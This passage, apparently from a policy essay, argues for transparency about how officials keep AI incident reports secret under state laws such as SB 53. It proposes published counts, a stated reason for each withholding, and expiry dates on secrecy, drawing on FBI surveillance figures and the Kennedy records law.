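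Readers can also grow too close to the people they check, like the aviation supervisor who let Southwest Airlines keep flying uninspected aircraft. The risk is greater with AI because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a large developer or hope to. Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. These would help, but a standard that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might leave hardly any readers who could understand the reports.

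Critics who accept some secrecy therefore want the public to see at least how officials use it. The easiest way is to publish counts. US intelligence agencies publish yearly surveillance figures, which show that the FBI's searches for Americans in one large database fell from almost 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. The FBI had begun tightening its rules before the first figure came out, so publication does not explain the whole drop, but it let outsiders see whether the new rules were working. Cal OES could publish how many AI reports it received, how many it passed to federal agencies and how long it took to review them, though SB 53 requires none of these figures.

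Agencies could also give a reason for each withholding. Since 1973, when someone sues for federal records, courts have commonly made the agency list what it is withholding and explain why. The state AI laws require developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish, but let officials withhold an incident report without explaining which part is dangerous. If officials had to give a one-line reason, an auditor or judge could later check it against the report.

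Expiry dates on secrecy and later release make that comparison possible, although the dates can be postponed. A 1992 US law required the government to release all records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017 unless the president certified that disclosure would cause identifiable harm. Successive presidents postponed the release of some records, and the last large batch came out only in March 2025. But each postponement required a public decision by the president, so the public knew that records were being withheld and who was responsible. Legislatures could set a much shorter period for AI incident reports, perhaps two years, and require the head of the agency to sign a public extension for each report that stays secret.
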